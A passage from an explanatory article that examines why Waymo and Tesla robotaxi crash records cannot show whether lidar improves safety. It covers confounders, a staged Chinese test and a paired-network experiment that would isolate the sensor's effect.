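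Waymo's Trent Victor accepts that the company has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Koopman estimates that doing so will take around 2 billion miles, which Waymo would not reach until about the end of 2034 at the same pace.

Specific kinds of rare failure are even harder to measure. A failure that has never happened in 271 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 3.9 million miles a week would have about two such failures a year.

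### Why a gap between fleets would not measure lidar

Even with enough miles to establish a difference between Waymo and Tesla, lidar would be only one of many possible causes. Waymo's own results vary widely by city. Its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles, although they use lidar in both. That is a tenth of the human rate in San Francisco and about a third in Los Angeles, so the choice of cities alone could produce a threefold difference between Waymo and Tesla.

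The hours differ as well. Waymo's service runs all night, while Tesla's had been extended to run from 6 a.m. to midnight, according to DoNews. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night. Tesla's record also leaves out many of the dark hours in which its cameras would have the most trouble, so it would overstate how well the cameras perform. Limiting the hours may still be a sensible safety measure.

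Speed also affects crash records. Henry Liu, who described the curse of rarity with Feng, told the journalist David Zipper that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on urban streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Slow driving leaves more time to react and makes collisions less harmful, with or without lidar. Waymo's cars also use detailed maps, which can show where to expect a crossing or a traffic light before any sensor detects it.

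People also affect the crash records of both fleets. When a safety monitor stops a Tesla before it hits something, the perception failure never enters the crash record. Drivers using Full Self-Driving do this all the time. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in the first nine months of 2026. That is enough for statistical analysis, but it includes only the failures that neither the car nor its driver prevented. City driving also rose from 36% to 42% of Full Self-Driving's miles in about a year, so a higher overall crash rate could mean only that people are using the system on harder roads.

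Remote operators can add crashes to a robotaxi's record. Motorhead found five crashes in which a Tesla employee was driving the robotaxi remotely, and in four, the car had first stopped or been unable to continue. A camera failure might explain why the car got stuck, but not how the operator then steered. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, include no similar case.

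Waymo has been driving without anyone at the wheel since 2020, and Tesla only since January 2026, so comparing them partly means comparing an old service with a new one. Comparing Tesla now with Waymo when it had driven the same number of miles would not solve this, because software and computers have improved so much since then.

Finally, the two records count crashes under partly different rules. NHTSA changed its reporting order after 16 June 2025, according to Waymo's (2025) data notes. Tesla launched its robotaxis six days later, so the new rules cover all of their crashes, but the old rules cover much of Waymo's history. Tesla at first withheld its crash descriptions as confidential, then released them, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*. Without the descriptions, nobody outside the company could tell whether a robotaxi had hit something or been hit by another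 car. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data.

Comparisons with ordinary drivers have a similar problem. Fortune compared the 14 crashes of Tesla's monitored robotaxis with the roughly four that Tesla's figures for human drivers would predict. But a company must report minor contact that a private driver might never report. According to DSHR's Blog, three of the first nine robotaxi crashes were probably minor contact of this kind.

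### A staged test in China

A test that puts every car through the same hazards removes most of these differences. In July 2025, the Chinese car site Dongchedi tested 36 cars with driver-assistance systems, many of which had lidar, in six dangerous situations on a closed motorway. Two camera-only Teslas, a Model 3 and a Model X, reportedly did best, avoiding a collision in five of the six. Musk said Tesla had done this without local training data.

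The result is good evidence that adding lidar is not enough to make a car safe, but much weaker evidence that cameras are better. If a car with lidar passed three of the six situations, and it and the Tesla were equally good, a gap at least that large in Tesla's favour would arise by chance about 27% of the time. The two Teslas also had similar software, so the second result adds less evidence than a result from an unrelated car would.

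A collision in such a test also does not show what caused it. A car might have detected the obstacle with its lidar but failed to brake because its software was tuned to avoid false alarms at motorway speeds. The Uber car in Tempe detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before it hit her. To learn about the sensors, Dongchedi would have needed each car's internal record of what it detected and when.

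Comparing one carmaker's crash rates before and after a sensor change avoids differences between companies, but the result also reflects anything else the carmaker changed at the same time. The Chinese carmaker Xpeng began dropping lidar from new models in late 2024, and the American carmaker Rivian announced in December 2025 that it would add lidar, but both also changed their computers and driving software. Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 has the same problem. An internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA has asked about, might contain a more direct comparison, but Tesla has not made it public.

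### How to isolate the sensor

A fair test would use one company's recordings from cars that carry both cameras and lidar. Engineers would train one network on all the sensor data and another on the camera images alone, using the same drives, labels and computing budget. They would have to train the camera network from scratch instead of switching off the lidar in the combined network, because a network trained with lidar learns to depend on it, as BEVFusion did in Ding and colleagues' tests.

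They would then run both networks on the same rare events. Most events would reveal nothing about the difference, because both networks would succeed or both would fail. Let $b$ be the number that only the camera network misses, and $c$ the number that only the combined network misses. If the lidar made no difference, $b$ and $c$ would be about equal, and

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would rarely be above 2 or below −2. Suppose that out of 1,000 events, both networks miss 40, only the camera network misses 60 and only the combined network misses 30. Then $z$ is $30/\sqrt{90}\approx 3.2$, which is strong evidence that lidar helps. A thousand events can settle this because both networks face exactly the same ones. Two separate fleets would need enormous mileage to meet comparable events.

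The choice of events could easily bias the result. If engineers collected only events that their current lidar-equipped cars had detected, the collection would leave out the people whom the combined system missed. They would need to add events from other sources, such as crash reports, roadside cameras and randomly chosen recordings that people have checked by hand.

Replaying the camera network's misses would show which of the missed objects are visible in the raw images. Engineers could then add similar examples of those objects to the training data and see whether the network stops missing them, as Elluswamy would expect.

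The same experiment could test the argument about input dimension. Engineers would train five copies of each network, along with five lidar-only networks, on different samples of drives. If the argument is right, the camera networks should disagree with one another about the rare events far more than the lidar networks do.

Recorded events cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier, so the company would also need closed-loop tests in a simulator that reproduces both sensors realistically. It could then run the camera network in its cars without letting it control them, and record each disagreement with the system that is driving. Waymo drives 3.9 million miles a week, so it could collect new rare events for such a test faster than any other operator of driverless cars with lidar in the United States.

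No company appears to have published a test like this. Waymo came closest to describing one when Thirumalai told Axios about removing sensors during training, but he gave no numbers and did not say whether Waymo had retrained the network each time. Public research has compared sensors on the same drives, as Tampuu and colleagues did in Estonia, but with small networks or datasets that contain few dangerous events. Waymo has the recordings to run a better comparison, and Mobileye may too.
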